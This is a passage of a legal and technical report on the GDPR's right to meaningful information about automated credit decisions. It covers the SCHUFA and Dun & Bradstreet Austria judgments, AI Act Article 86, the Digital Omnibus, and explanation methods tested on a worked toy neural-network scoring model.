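# Testing explanations of AI decisions against the GDPR's "meaningful information about the logic involved" standard

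## The legal rule, learned models and the example used throughout

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. It gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a machine alone makes certain important decisions about them. Credit is the standard example. A lender's model refuses an applicant, the applicant asks why, and an engineer at the lender runs a tool on the model that produces, for example, a ranked list of factors. A compliance officer at the lender, or later an official or a judge, may then have to decide whether that list satisfies the law. Few of these people could redo the engineer's calculation.

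Engineers have many tools for explaining a model's decisions, and two of them can give different explanations of the same refusal. So it matters whether the legal standard can separate the explanations a lender may rely on from those it may not. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU read the standard as a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The phrase "actually applied" suggests that an explanation can be checked, though how far depends partly on the wording of the law and partly on what kind of thing a model is.

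### The wording of the law

The European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) uses the same phrase, "meaningful information about the logic involved", in Articles 13(2)(f), 14(2)(g) and 15(1)(h). The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, must give this information to the data subject, the person whose data it processes ("the person" from here on). In the example used here, the controller is the lender.

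The controller must disclose "the existence of automated decision-making, including profiling", where Article 22 covers the decision. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for instance to predict whether they will pay their debts. The controller must also provide the meaningful information about the logic, "at least in those cases" that Article 22 covers. Finally, it must explain "the significance and the envisaged consequences of such processing for the data subject", so a lender has to tell people what a low score leads to.

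The three articles differ in what sets them off.

| Provision | When it applies | When the information is due |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13(2)(f) | The controller collects data from the person | At the time of collection |
| Article 14(2)(g) | The controller obtains data from another source | Within a reasonable period, at most one month; sooner if the controller contacts the person or passes the data on before then |
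| Article 15(1)(h) | The person asks for access | Without undue delay, at most one month after the request; up to two months more if the complexity and number of requests make that necessary |

One loan application can trigger all three. The applicant enters an income on a form, the lender fetches a payment history from a credit bureau, and the applicant makes an access request after being refused. When the applicant fills in the form, the lender has not yet made a decision and can only describe how its system works in general. By the time of the access request, there may be a particular refusal to explain. The same wording applies on both occasions, which contributed to a long dispute over whether the GDPR gives a right to an explanation of individual decisions.

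The exceptions differ too. Under Article 13, the controller need not provide information the person already has. Article 14 adds further exceptions, including disproportionate effort and professional secrecy. An access request is harder to avoid. The controller must normally answer it free of charge, and to charge a fee or refuse because the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", it must prove that the request is. If the controller takes no action, it must explain why within a month and tell the person that they can complain to the supervisory authority (the public body that enforces the GDPR) or bring a claim in court. Article 15 also entitles the person to a copy of the data, so an applicant can check whether the lender had the right moving date.

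In every case, Article 12(1) requires the answer to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, and to use clear and plain language. A forty-page technical annex would be unlikely to meet these requirements, even if it were entirely accurate.

Article 22 defines the decisions at stake. Its first paragraph gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This report calls such decisions "automated decisions". A controller may still make them if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, Article 22(3) requires safeguards that include at least the rights to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision.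 A law that authorises automated decisions must lay down its own safeguards.

Recital 71 includes the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment" among suitable safeguards, but Article 22(3) does not list it. The recital gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of the decisions it covers. *Why controllers are accountable for automatic decision making under the GDPR*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, treats the right to an explanation as an addition to the three safeguards in the article.

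Recital 71's weight depends on the legal standing of recitals, the numbered paragraphs that come before the articles of an EU law and give its reasons. The articles are binding. The recitals explain the intent behind them, according to the law firm ISW Legal's page *GDPR Recitals*. A recital cannot create a duty that no article contains, but a court can use one to interpret an unclear article. In 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU relied on recital 71 to interpret Article 15(1)(h), which is part of the right of access. The explanation that Article 22(3) leaves out thus became part of the law through that right.

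Some of this may change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. The member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that talks between the institutions cannot start until the European Parliament also has a position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, gave February as the expected date.

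The Commission had wanted to restructure Article 22. An early Council draft appeared to drop that idea, as the digital rights network EDRi noted in March in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A later draft of 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), still has a recital that would let a controller rely on the contract exception even where a human could have taken the same decision. That would make it easier for lenders to automate refusals lawfully. The May draft would also relax Article 13 for simple dealings, such as a craftsman's with clients, but leave the separate duties under Article 15 in place. Automated credit scoring seems unlikely to qualify for that exemption, which covers only foreseeable, non-complex processing that is unlikely to create a high risk. As of December 2026, none of these amendments is law, so the 2016 wording still applies.

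### Why a learned model's rule is hard to read

IAPP points out that a controller required to explain its criteria must first know what they are, and concludes that the algorithm may not be a "black box". The requirement is trivial to meet for a lending rule that a manager has written down. If the rule is to refuse anyone who earns under €1,500 a month, the lender can explain a refusal by quoting the rule.

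In a learned model, the rule comes from training on past data rather than from a person writing it. The developers choose a form of calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and supply records of past loans, including whether each borrower repaid. A training procedure repeatedly compares the model's predictions with the actual outcomes and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The calculation then uses the final parameters to turn an application into a score.

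An engineer with access to the model can print every one of those numbers and repeat any calculation exactly, so the rule is not secret in the ordinary sense, but the printout does not give a reason for a decision. Many learned models are neural networks, in which the inputs pass through connected units. Each unit multiplies what it receives by weights, adds up the results, and passes on a number that depends on the total. The units between the inputs and the final score are called hidden units, and training does not label them. One might respond to a mixture that has no ordinary name, such as a recent move, several small debts and a short employment record. The effect of one input can also depend on the others. A recent move may barely affect one applicant's score but decide the outcome for another, so there may be no single number in the printout that is "the weight of having moved".

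Knowing what the model is for does not show how it reaches its predictions either. Two models trained on the same records can predict repayment about equally well using different information, such as employment history in one and the pattern of past debts in the other. A lender may therefore know that its model is accurate without knowing which procedure the model applied to a given person.

Some learned models can be short enough to read, such as a table of points with six entries derived from data. Models become harder to understand as they have more parameters and as their inputs interact more.

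### What an engineer can offer instead

Interpretability researchers develop methods for finding out what learned models do. An interpretability output is whatever such a method produces, whether scores, examples, diagrams, labels or text.

The ranked list from the opening is probably a feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the difference between the applicant's result and a reference result, such as the average applicant's score. The shares depend on the choice of reference and on how the method divides an effect that two inputs produce only together.

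A counterfactual explanation describes how the inputs would have had to differ for the result to change, for example that the lender would have approved the loan at a certain higher income. An engineer can find one by running the model again on altered inputs, without examining its internal workings. A single refusal usually has many true counterfactual explanations, so someone has to choose which to send.

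A surrogate model is a simpler model, often a short decision tree, that an engineer fits to imitate the original and then examines in its place. The surrogate's rule is easy to read, but the original model can reach the same decision about an applicant in a different way.

An internal explanation describes the result in terms of the model's own parts. These may be single units, learned features (patterns of activity that seem to stand for something, such as financial strain) or circuits (connected groups of parts that together carry out a step of the calculation). This kind of explanation comes closest to how the model works, but people usually have to decide what each part stands for, and they can get it wrong.

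The last kind comes from language models, the systems behind chatbots. A lender can give a language model a loan application and ask for a decision with written reasoning. The reasoning will usually be fluent, but the model generates it in the same way as any other text. It may describe what led to the decision, or it may only resemble what people write when they turn down a loan.

The doubt here is about an explanation's faithfulness, the technical term for how closely it matches what the model computed. Fluent wording and neat charts are not evidence of faithfulness.

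### Acceptance tests

Engineers use acceptance tests to decide whether to take delivery of a product. The parties agree in advance on the criteria, the evidence needed for each one and the condition for passing. For example, a lender buying scoring software might require an answer within two seconds for 99 of every 100 applications, and ask for the log of 10,000 trial runs as evidence. The software then either passes or fails, and the supplier cannot argue afterwards that speed was unimportant.

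Setting the criteria first matters even more with explanations, because an engineer with five tools can run them all and send the output that reads best or makes the lender look best. If the lender chooses its criteria after seeing the outputs, it will be tempted to choose ones that the output it prefers already meets.

The GDPR sets no numerical threshold for "meaningful", prescribes no test method and specifies no level of accuracy. Anyone designing a test therefore has to derive criteria from the articles and the Court's interpretation of them, and judge whether each criterion follows from the law or is just good engineering practice. If too few criteria follow from the law, nearly anything that looks like an explanation will meet the standard.

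### The example model

A tiny neural network supplies the worked numbers from here on. It takes three inputs: the applicant's monthly income in euros, and two yes-or-no facts. M is 1 if the applicant missed a payment in the last 24 months, and otherwise 0. A is 1 if the applicant has lived at the current address for under 12 months, and otherwise 0. One hidden unit, h, combines M and A, and the model then works out a score:

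h = max(0, M + A − 1)

Score = 40 + income/100 − 10M − 4A − 12h

The lender approves a score of 50 or more and refuses anything lower. The expression for h means "take M + A − 1, but never go below zero". Since M and A can only be 0 or 1, h is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. The score therefore drops by a further 12 points when an applicant has both missed a payment and recently moved.

The applicant earns €1,800 a month, missed one payment within the 24 months, and moved in 8 months ago. So M = 1, A = 1 and h = 1, and the score is 40 + 18 − 10 − 4 − 12 = 32. This is 18 points too low, so the lender refuses the application. At the same income, the four combinations of M and A give the following results.

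| | At the address 12 months or more (A = 0) | Under 12 months (A = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment (M = 0) | 58, approval | 54, approval |
| Missed payment (M = 1) | 48, refusal | 32, refusal |

Even here, one cannot quite read the rule directly from the formula. Suppose the applicant asks how many points they lost because of the missed payment. The formula multiplies M by 10. But removing the missed payment and leaving everything else unchanged raises the score by 22, from 32 to 54, because the hidden unit also switches off. Both figures correctly describe something in the model, and an applicant who received only one, without being told what it measured, could easily mistake it for the other.

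The model is invented. Its numbers don't come from training, and no lender uses it. It has eight parameters, not counting the cut-off of 50, whereas real models can have thousands or millions and large language models have billions. Its one hidden unit also has an obvious meaning, which is not typical. Readers can work out by hand what the model did with the applicant's data and check an explanation against the result. A method that does well on this model would still need to be tested on one of realistic size.

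## Deciding whether an explanation is owed and at what level

The applicant with 32 points has asked the lender for its reasons. Before an engineer runs any tool, the lender must establish whether Article 15(1)(h) entitles the applicant to an explanation. If it does, the lender must also determine whether to explain how its scoring works in general or why it refused this application. Legal scholars argued over the second question for years, and the Court's 2025 judgment settles only part of it.

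### The three conditions

The duty to explain applies to automated decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, the Court of Justice (CJEU) split the definition in Article 22(1) into three conditions that must all be met: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects.

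The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court interpreted the word broadly, partly because under recital 71 a decision "may include a measure". An automatic online refusal, which the recital gives as an example, clearly counts as a decision.

"Similarly significant" has no definition either. In its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018), the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national regulators that the European Data Protection Board replaced that year, considered whether a decision could significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether the effect would be prolonged or permanent, and whether it could lead to exclusion or discrimination. Its examples include eligibility for credit. The sums can be small, as in the 2025 case before the Court of Justice of the EU, which began with a mobile phone contract at €10 a month.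 The Court answered on the basis that Article 22 applied, though nobody had asked it whether €10 a month was enough for the effect to be similarly significant.

The Working Party was mainly worried about token reviewers when it interpreted "solely". For human involvement to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and must consider all the relevant data. If an employee clicks "confirm" on every refusal, the decisions still fall under Article 22. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the Court cited them in 2025, so a lender would be unwise to ignore them.

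### When a credit score is itself the decision

Deciding whether an explanation is owed is harder when a lender buys its scores from a credit agency, as many do. One such agency, SCHUFA, sells its clients predictions of whether consumers will pay. After a lender received negative information from SCHUFA and turned OQ down, she asked the agency for the data it held on her and for the erasure of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave OQ her score and described its methods in broad terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of Hesse rejected her complaint in June 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

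The CJEU held that a credit agency can itself be making the decision when it calculates a score, if its client "draws strongly" on that score. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low, which gives the score "a determining role" in whether the applicant gets the loan.

The Court's other reason was that applicants might otherwise get no explanation. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would have no duty to explain its score, and the bank, which might have that duty, would generally not know how the score was calculated. The Court also read Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it. An agency whose scores count as decisions therefore needs an exception under Article 22(2) to produce them lawfully, and must also explain them to people who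 ask.

A critic on Verfassungsblog (2023), an academic blog on public law, objected that it is far from clear that a score is a decision, and that the conclusion rests on a finding of fact by the referring court. The objection is fair, and it means that whether an agency owes an explanation depends on how its clients behave, which the agency may not know. The same score could be a decision when it goes to a bank that nearly always follows it, but only information when it goes to a bank that often does not.

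### What follows when a human takes part

SCHUFA changed the stage at which human involvement is assessed. The Court applied the "solely automated" test to the agency's calculation of the score, which involved no human. It considered the bank employee only under the third condition, as part of the evidence on how much the score affected the applicant. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, human involvement at the bank made no difference because employees followed the scores in almost all credit decisions.

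The lender in the example built its own model, so there is no gap between agency and bank, and it is less certain that the Court's reasoning carries over. The argument about a determining role does not depend on the number of companies, though, and the Working Party's test of meaningful review calls for much the same evidence. Suppose the lender's loan officers look at 1,000 applications a year that score under 50. If they approve 4 of them, the score plays the determining role and the officers' review is a formality. If they approve 300, after reading bank statements the model never sees, the lender has a good case that people decide. The Court gave no figure for the cases in between. A lender that wants to rely on its officers' review should at least log how often they depart from the score and why.

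If the officers really do decide, the GDPR may still require an explanation. It requires meaningful information about the logic "at least in those cases" that fall under Article 22, and "at least" suggests that there may be others. The general duty of fair and transparent processing arguably sometimes requires an account of the logic even where a human made the final choice. The Working Party called providing one good practice but went no further. In 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU gave an answer for automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22(1) and did not address other decisions.

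Such an applicant still has the ordinary right of access. The Court treated a credit profile that a company generates as personal data the person can ask for, so the applicant could obtain the figure of 32. The GDPR does not clearly entitle them to an account of how the lender arrived at it. Lenders therefore have an incentive to put a human somewhere in the process, so authorities have reason to check what that person does.

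### The dispute over levels

*Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist...* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) made two distinctions that framed the debate. The first is between explanations of "system functionality", meaning how a system works in general, and explanations of a specific decision, meaning the reasons and individual circumstances behind one result. This report calls these "system-level" and "decision-level" explanations. The second is between explanations given before a decision and those given afterwards. The combinations for the example model are as follows.

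| | Before the decision | After the decision |
|---|---|---|
| System-level | "We score income, missed payments in the last 24 months and time at your address. You need 50 points." | The same statement |
| Decision-level | Nothing to explain yet | "You scored 32. Your missed payment and your recent move together cost you 26 points." |

The empty cell carries much of their argument, because an Article 13 notice, due when the lender collects the data, can only be system-level.

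They then looked for a right to a decision-level explanation elsewhere in the GDPR but found none. Article 22(3) omits the explanation mentioned in recital 71, and the legislators had removed similar wording from earlier drafts of the article. An access request under Article 15 can arrive after a refusal, so the timing argument does not work there. They relied instead on the wording Article 15 shares with Articles 13 and 14, and on the duty to describe "envisaged" consequences, which seems forward-looking. If the same words have the same meaning in all three articles, an applicant who asks after a refusal gets only what the lender could have told them beforehand.

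This last step is the weak one, because the same words can require different content at different times. A duty to tell a traveller "what is known about the train" means giving them the timetable in the morning and explaining the delay in the evening.

Selbst and Powles (2017) disputed the distinction in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*. In their view, information is meaningful if it helps the person exercise their rights, and a general description may be useless for that. They also argued that the two levels are not really separate for most learned models, because a trained model is a fixed calculation. Anyone with a complete description of it and the applicant's data can work out the result. In the example model, a reader can work out the 32 points without waiting for the lender.

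However, the argument only works if the description is complete. In practice, lenders send applicants summaries rather than the whole calculation, and the Court has since held that a complex formula alone would not be a sufficient explanation. A summary of the system may leave out what mattered in a particular case, so the distinction still holds for the documents people receive, even if it is hard to defend for the model as a mathematical object.

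In *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists...*, Malgieri and Comandé (2017) preferred the term "legibility", meaning that people should be able to understand both the data and how an algorithm uses them. They concluded that the GDPR's articles, read together with recital 71, support a right to this. They also distinguished an algorithm's architecture from its implementation, which covers how an organisation uses it in a particular setting and with what effects. The distinction matters for credit because much of what decides an application lies outside the model.

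Edwards and Veale (2017) were more doubtful about a right to an explanation. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* they separated "model-centric" explanations, which describe the model as a whole, from "subject-centric" ones, which describe how it behaves around one person's data. They thought the second kind more useful to individuals. But they also thought the right's legal basis was shaky, and warned that it leaves the work of policing algorithms to people with little time or expertise. They put more hope in other parts of the GDPR, such as impact assessments and certification. Their criticism of the right's usefulness can still be correct even though the Court has now confirmed that the right exists.

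### "On an aggregate level"

The regulators' guidelines can be read as supporting either a general or a decision-level explanation. In one passage, the Working Party told controllers to find simple ways of describing the rationale behind a decision or the criteria used to reach it, which sounds close to a decision-level explanation. In its discussion of Article 15, however, it asked for general information rather than an explanation of a particular decision, notably the factors taken into account and their respective weight "on an aggregate level". It added that this information should also help the person to challenge the decision.

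Advocate General Pikamäe repeated that formula in his Opinion in SCHUFA in March 2023, which advised the Court but did not bind it. He also demanded sufficiently detailed explanations of how the agency calculates the score and of the reasons for a certain result. The Opinion is therefore better authority for combining the two levels than for giving aggregate weights alone. The Court's December judgment did not address the point.

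Whether aggregate weights can help anyone challenge a decision depends on the model. Suppose that four in five of the lender's applicants have been at their address for at least 12 months, and that one in ten has missed a payment. In the example model a missed payment costs 10 points for a settled applicant and 22 for one who has just moved. Averaged over everyone who applies, that is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 22 = 12.4 points.

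A recent move costs 4 points without a missed payment and 16 with one, so its average is

0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 16 = 5.2 points.

A lender could publish both averages in good faith, but no applicant loses exactly 12.4 points for a missed payment. The applicant with 32 points lost 22 for one, nearly twice that figure.

The averages can even suggest the wrong outcome. Suppose an applicant earns €2,800, missed a payment and has recently moved. Income brings them to 68 points, and subtracting the two averages leaves 50.4, which would mean approval. But the model gives them 68 − 10 − 4 − 12 = 42, so the lender refuses. Given the aggregate weights, the applicant would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the lender had made a mistake, and would contest the refusal on that ground.

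The problem would disappear in a model that only adds up points, with no hidden unit, because each factor would take the same number of points from everyone. The guidelines' approach therefore suits old-fashioned scorecards rather well. It becomes less reliable as inputs interact more, and lenders often choose learned models to capture those interactions.

### What the 2025 judgment settled

In paragraph 57 of its judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives the person "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism behind the automated decision functioned and of the result of that decision. Explaining the mechanism is system-level, although it concerns the mechanism to which this person was subject, while explaining the result is decision-level. An applicant who makes an access request after an automated refusal can therefore ask for both, and the narrow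 reading of Article 15 is no longer tenable.

The Court cited the 2018 guidelines twice, for their advice on tangible examples and on simple ways of giving the rationale, but did not repeat their sentence about aggregate weights. This omission does not make aggregate information unlawful. Such information may still be a sensible way to describe the mechanism, but it can hardly serve as the explanation of a result.

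Paragraph 46 is harder to interpret. There the Court recalled its statement in SCHUFA that the right of access under Article 15(1)(h) "forms a whole" with the duties in Articles 13(2)(f) and 14(2)(g). Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had used the shared wording to argue that Article 15 requires only a system-level explanation. One could now argue the reverse, that the notices under Articles 13 and 14 must give decision-level explanations too.

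A lender cannot explain an individual decision in its Article 13 notice, because it has not yet scored the application. The phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" is more naturally read as covering whatever logic there is to explain at the time. On this reading, the applicant gets a system-level notice when filling in the form and, on request after the refusal, an explanation of both the system and the individual decision.

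Article 14 is harder to apply, because its notice can be due after the decision. A lender may fetch a payment history from a credit bureau, refuse the loan within seconds, and send the notice three weeks later. The Court also noted in paragraph 64 that Article 14 covers personal data a controller generates itself, which seems to include credit scores. The Court was answering questions about an access request under Article 15(1)(h), and left open whether the lender must explain such a refusal without being asked. Having to volunteer reasons to every refused applicant would be a large duty to infer from a remark about context. But the lender cannot argue here that there was no decision to explain when the notice was due. A careful lender might include a short statement of reasons in the refusal itself, which would also avoid some access requests.

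### Global and local methods

Engineers distinguish between global and local explanation methods. A global method describes a model's behaviour across all possible inputs. It may report which features matter most on average, or fit a surrogate model for the whole population of applicants. A local method describes the model's behaviour at or around one input. The feature attribution and the counterfactual explanation from the previous section are usually local. This distinction resembles the one between system-level and decision-level explanations, but a global output does not automatically serve as a system-level explanation, or a local output as a decision-level one.

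This is useful as a first sorting. A compliance officer can use it to see, for example, that a chart of average importance does not answer the applicant's question about the refusal. The averages of 12.4 and 5.2 are global outputs, and they were wrong when applied to one person.

The law is concerned with a decision, which can depend on more than the model that an interpretability method examines. In SCHUFA, the "system" spanned two companies, and the score counted as a decision because the bank habitually followed it. Even within a single lender, several factors that determine the result are outside the model.

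- **The cut-off.** The example model gives 48 points to an applicant on €1,800 with a missed payment and a settled address. With a cut-off of 50 the lender refuses. With 45 it would approve. A manager may have moved the line last month because the lender was short of funds, and no analysis of the model would reveal it.
- **Policy rules.** Suppose the lender also refuses anyone who already has two loans with it, whatever their score. An applicant with 58 points and two loans gets a refusal, and a feature attribution will faithfully explain a score that had nothing to do with it.
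- **Data sources.** The value M = 1 comes from somewhere. If the credit bureau has confused the applicant with a namesake, "you missed a payment" correctly describes what the model received and is false about the person. To contest it, they need to know that the entry came from the bureau.

Technical methods also blur the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a single decision. When a local attribution compares a person with the average applicant, the explanation of that person's decision partly describes the whole population. Engineers often build a global feature ranking by averaging thousands of local attributions. If the system is a short written rule, such as refusing applicants below a fixed income, one sentence can explain both the system and the decision.

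The lender should therefore begin by tracing the application's path from the data sources, through the model and any rules, to the refusal letter. It needs to do this before it can identify which step an interpretability method could explain. In the example, that step is the score. The explanation of the result must also state that the lender required 50 points and where it obtained the record of the missed payment.

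### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation, which covers some decisions in which a human takes part.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who explains | The controller | The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the AI system |
| Decisions covered | Those based solely on automated processing | Those the deployer takes on the basis of output from most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III |
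| Effect required | Legal or similarly significant | The same, where the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights |
| What the person gets | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | The role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

Annex III of the AI Act includes systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of individuals. Article 86 does not contain the word "solely", so the duty to explain still applies when a loan officer seriously considers the score and then makes their own decision. The article explicitly requires an explanation of the individual decision, but that explanation may be less detailed. A few sentences from the officer could cover "the main elements of the decision" without explaining how the model arrived at a score of 32.

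Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. Since the 2025 judgment, the GDPR has provided that right for fully automated refusals, so Article 86 mainly covers decisions in which people have a real part. When a lender buys a score from an agency, Article 86 may also recreate the difficulty in SCHUFA, because the lender has to explain the score but the agency holds the details.

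Under the original Act, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026, together with most of the high-risk rules. The EU has since postponed those rules. The Council confirmed a compromise text on 13 May (Digital Watch, *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, 2026), and the amendments have been in force since July (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). In November 2025, the Commission had proposed delaying Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which classify high-risk systems and set out the duties of those who make and use them, until December 2027 at the latest for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so if the adopted amendment kept to that scope, the right has applied since August.

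The rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those the proposal postponed, so a lender might still argue that no system is legally "high-risk" yet and that Article 86 therefore doesn't apply. But Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists. The lender's argument is plausible, but relying on it to refuse an explanation is risky, and the explanation would take only a few sentences.

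### The Digital Omnibus

The data part of the Digital Omnibus could change both who may automate a refusal and who may demand an explanation of one.

The Commission proposed to replace the opening of Article 22, which gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, with a statement that such decisions are allowed "only where" an exception applies. This is close in substance to the prohibition in principle that the CJEU found in the present wording. The larger change would widen the contract exception. Today a lender has to show that automation is necessary for the contract, and the fact that loan officers could make the decision counts against the lender. Under the proposal, that fact would no longer count against the lender.

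The Council's drafts went back and forth on the article's structure. The 22 June draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), restores the wording of a right but attaches the exceptions to the same paragraph. Its recital 38 keeps the wider contract exception.

None of this changes the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved". The June draft amends Articles 12, 13 and 22, but not Articles 14 or 15. Its new exemption from Article 13, for craftsmen and sports clubs, expressly excludes controllers that make automated decisions. A wider contract exception might lead to more explanations, because lenders would have less reason to add a human reviewer just to stay outside Article 22.

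The Commission's proposed changes to access requests could work against applicants. A controller could charge for a request or refuse it if the person was abusing the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data", and would need only reasonable grounds to believe that a request was excessive. Some lenders would surely try this on applicants who want an explanation so they can contest a credit refusal. They ought to fail, because the Court of Justice of the EU has said that the main purpose of Article 15(1)(h) is to enable people to contest the decision, but the applicant might have to go to an authority to establish that.

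The Council of the EU's June draft replaced the test of purpose with one of "abusive intention", which the controller would have to demonstrate. The recital's examples include someone who makes a request hoping for a refusal so they can claim compensation, and someone who offers to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. An ordinary refused applicant fits neither description, but another example, a request intended "to adversely affect a judicial procedure", is vaguer and could cause trouble for people already suing the lender.

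The Council of the EU did not adopt that draft as its position. It took the item off its agenda at the end of June after eight governments, led by Germany, asked for more time. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* reported that the text of 21 October passed against the votes of Germany, Austria and Estonia. Cornelißen found that the position would make it easier to refuse unfounded or excessive access requests, but that the Council's press release does not specify how far this goes. The June wording therefore shows only the direction of the talks. A lender has to consult the October mandate, document 14756/26, to which White links, for the exact terms on Article 22 and access requests.

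The European Council urged the institutions to finish all the pending omnibus packages before the end of 2026. They will miss that date for the data part because the Parliament's position is not due until February 2027. According to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026), the political camps in Parliament were still far apart in early October. In the negotiations that follow, either side may still give up its wording on access requests for something it wants more.

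## Turning the Court's 2025 judgment into test criteria

The applicant with 32 points can ask the lender to explain both how its scoring works and why it refused the loan. The lender needs criteria for judging whether an answer is good enough, and most of them have to come from the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) judgment. The case suits this purpose well because the Austrian court that referred it to the Court of Justice had nearly the same problem. It had to order a company to hand over "meaningful information" in terms exact enough for an official to tell whether the company had complied.

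### A phone contract at €10 a month

A mobile phone operator refused to enter into or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which found that she was not creditworthy enough. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. D&B challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from telling her more than it already had.

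CK had received a score and a statement that D&B had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that this did not let her understand how D&B had arrived at its prediction. Similarly, if the applicant in the example were told only that income, payment history and address count equally, the applicant still would not know how many points each is worth or how many the lender requires.

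The score is also hard to reconcile with a refusal over €10 a month, because it rated CK's credit standing as very good. In its reference to the Court of Justice, Vienna's administrative court thought it highly probable that D&B's information was contrary to the facts (Verwaltungsgericht Wien, 2022).

The 2019 ruling was final, but D&B disclosed nothing more. CK asked the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, to act, but it refused because it thought D&B had already done enough. When she appealed, the Verwaltungsgericht Wien had to write the enforcement order itself. Under Austrian law, such an order must state exactly what the company has to do, since the company faces a daily penalty until it complies. The phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" was too vague for that, so the court asked a university professor to work out what it meant in practice.

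### What the court's expert asked for

The expert's report of February 2022 is the most concrete specification in the case. It began with four items of minimum information, and the expert added a list of other people's scores. In the example model, they would look like this.

| The expert's item | What the lender would supply |
|---|---|
| The personal data behind each factor | Income of €1,800 a month, one missed payment in the last 24 months, 8 months at the address |
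| A formula that produces the score when one inserts the person's values | Score = 40 + income/100 − 10M − 4A − 12h, where h = max(0, M + A − 1) |
| The value given to the person for each factor | 18 points for income; M = 1 and A = 1, so h = 1 |
| The intervals within which different data receive the same value | Any stay under 12 months gives A = 1, and any longer stay gives A = 0 |
| Comparison scores | Other applicants' data and scores under the same formula |

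The intervals were meant to show CK how close she was to a different value. According to the Verwaltungsgericht Wien, the expert also wanted the lowest and highest value each factor could take, and the nearest points at which CK's value would have changed. The applicant in the example would learn that the address counts against them for another four months.

The comparison scores were meant to test whether D&B had really used the formula. CK could not tell this from the formula and her own data, which only let her follow the calculation, because a company can always write a formula that gives the right answer for one person. The expert therefore wanted a list of all the scores, at least 100, that D&B had issued with the same calculation rule in the six months before and after CK's. D&B would document all 100 in the same way as hers, or let the court choose at least 25 to document, and explain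 any score that did not fit. If doubts remained, an expert would get access to D&B's systems.

Such a list might not reveal that the disclosed formula is incomplete. Suppose the lender leaves out the hidden unit and discloses the score as 40 + income/100 − 10M − 4A. The applicant with 32 points would notice, because that formula gives 44. But an applicant on the same income who missed a payment and has a settled address gets 48 either way, so only other people's scores could expose the omission. Assume, as before, that one applicant in ten has missed a payment and one in five has recently moved, and that the two are unrelated. Then 2 in 100 applicants have done both. A random sample of 25 would contain none of them about 60% of the time (0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.60), and a random sample of 100 about 13% of the time. A court could do better by choosing 25 cases that cover the unusual combinations than by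 drawing 100 at random.

### How the Court reached "procedure and principles"

The Verwaltungsgericht Wien asked, among other things, whether information is meaningful only if the person can find out whether the decision was really based on it. The Court of Justice combined this question with those about content. It then considered whether a person can demand "an exhaustive explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, by examining the wording, context and purpose of Article 15(1)(h).

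To interpret "meaningful", the Court compared the language versions of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese words (*nuttige*, *úteis*) mean useful, and the Romanian one (*pertinente*) means relevant. The Spanish and Polish words stress importance. The English and German words can mean either that the information is easy to understand or that it has some value. The Court held that these meanings complement each other, so a lender cannot defend a useless answer on the ground that it is clear.

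The Court also compared language versions to interpret "logic". The Czech version uses a word that translates as "procedure" and the Polish version one that translates as "principles", and the Court adopted both meanings. In paragraph 43 it concluded that the provision covers "all relevant information" about the procedure and principles by which a controller uses personal data to obtain a specific result.

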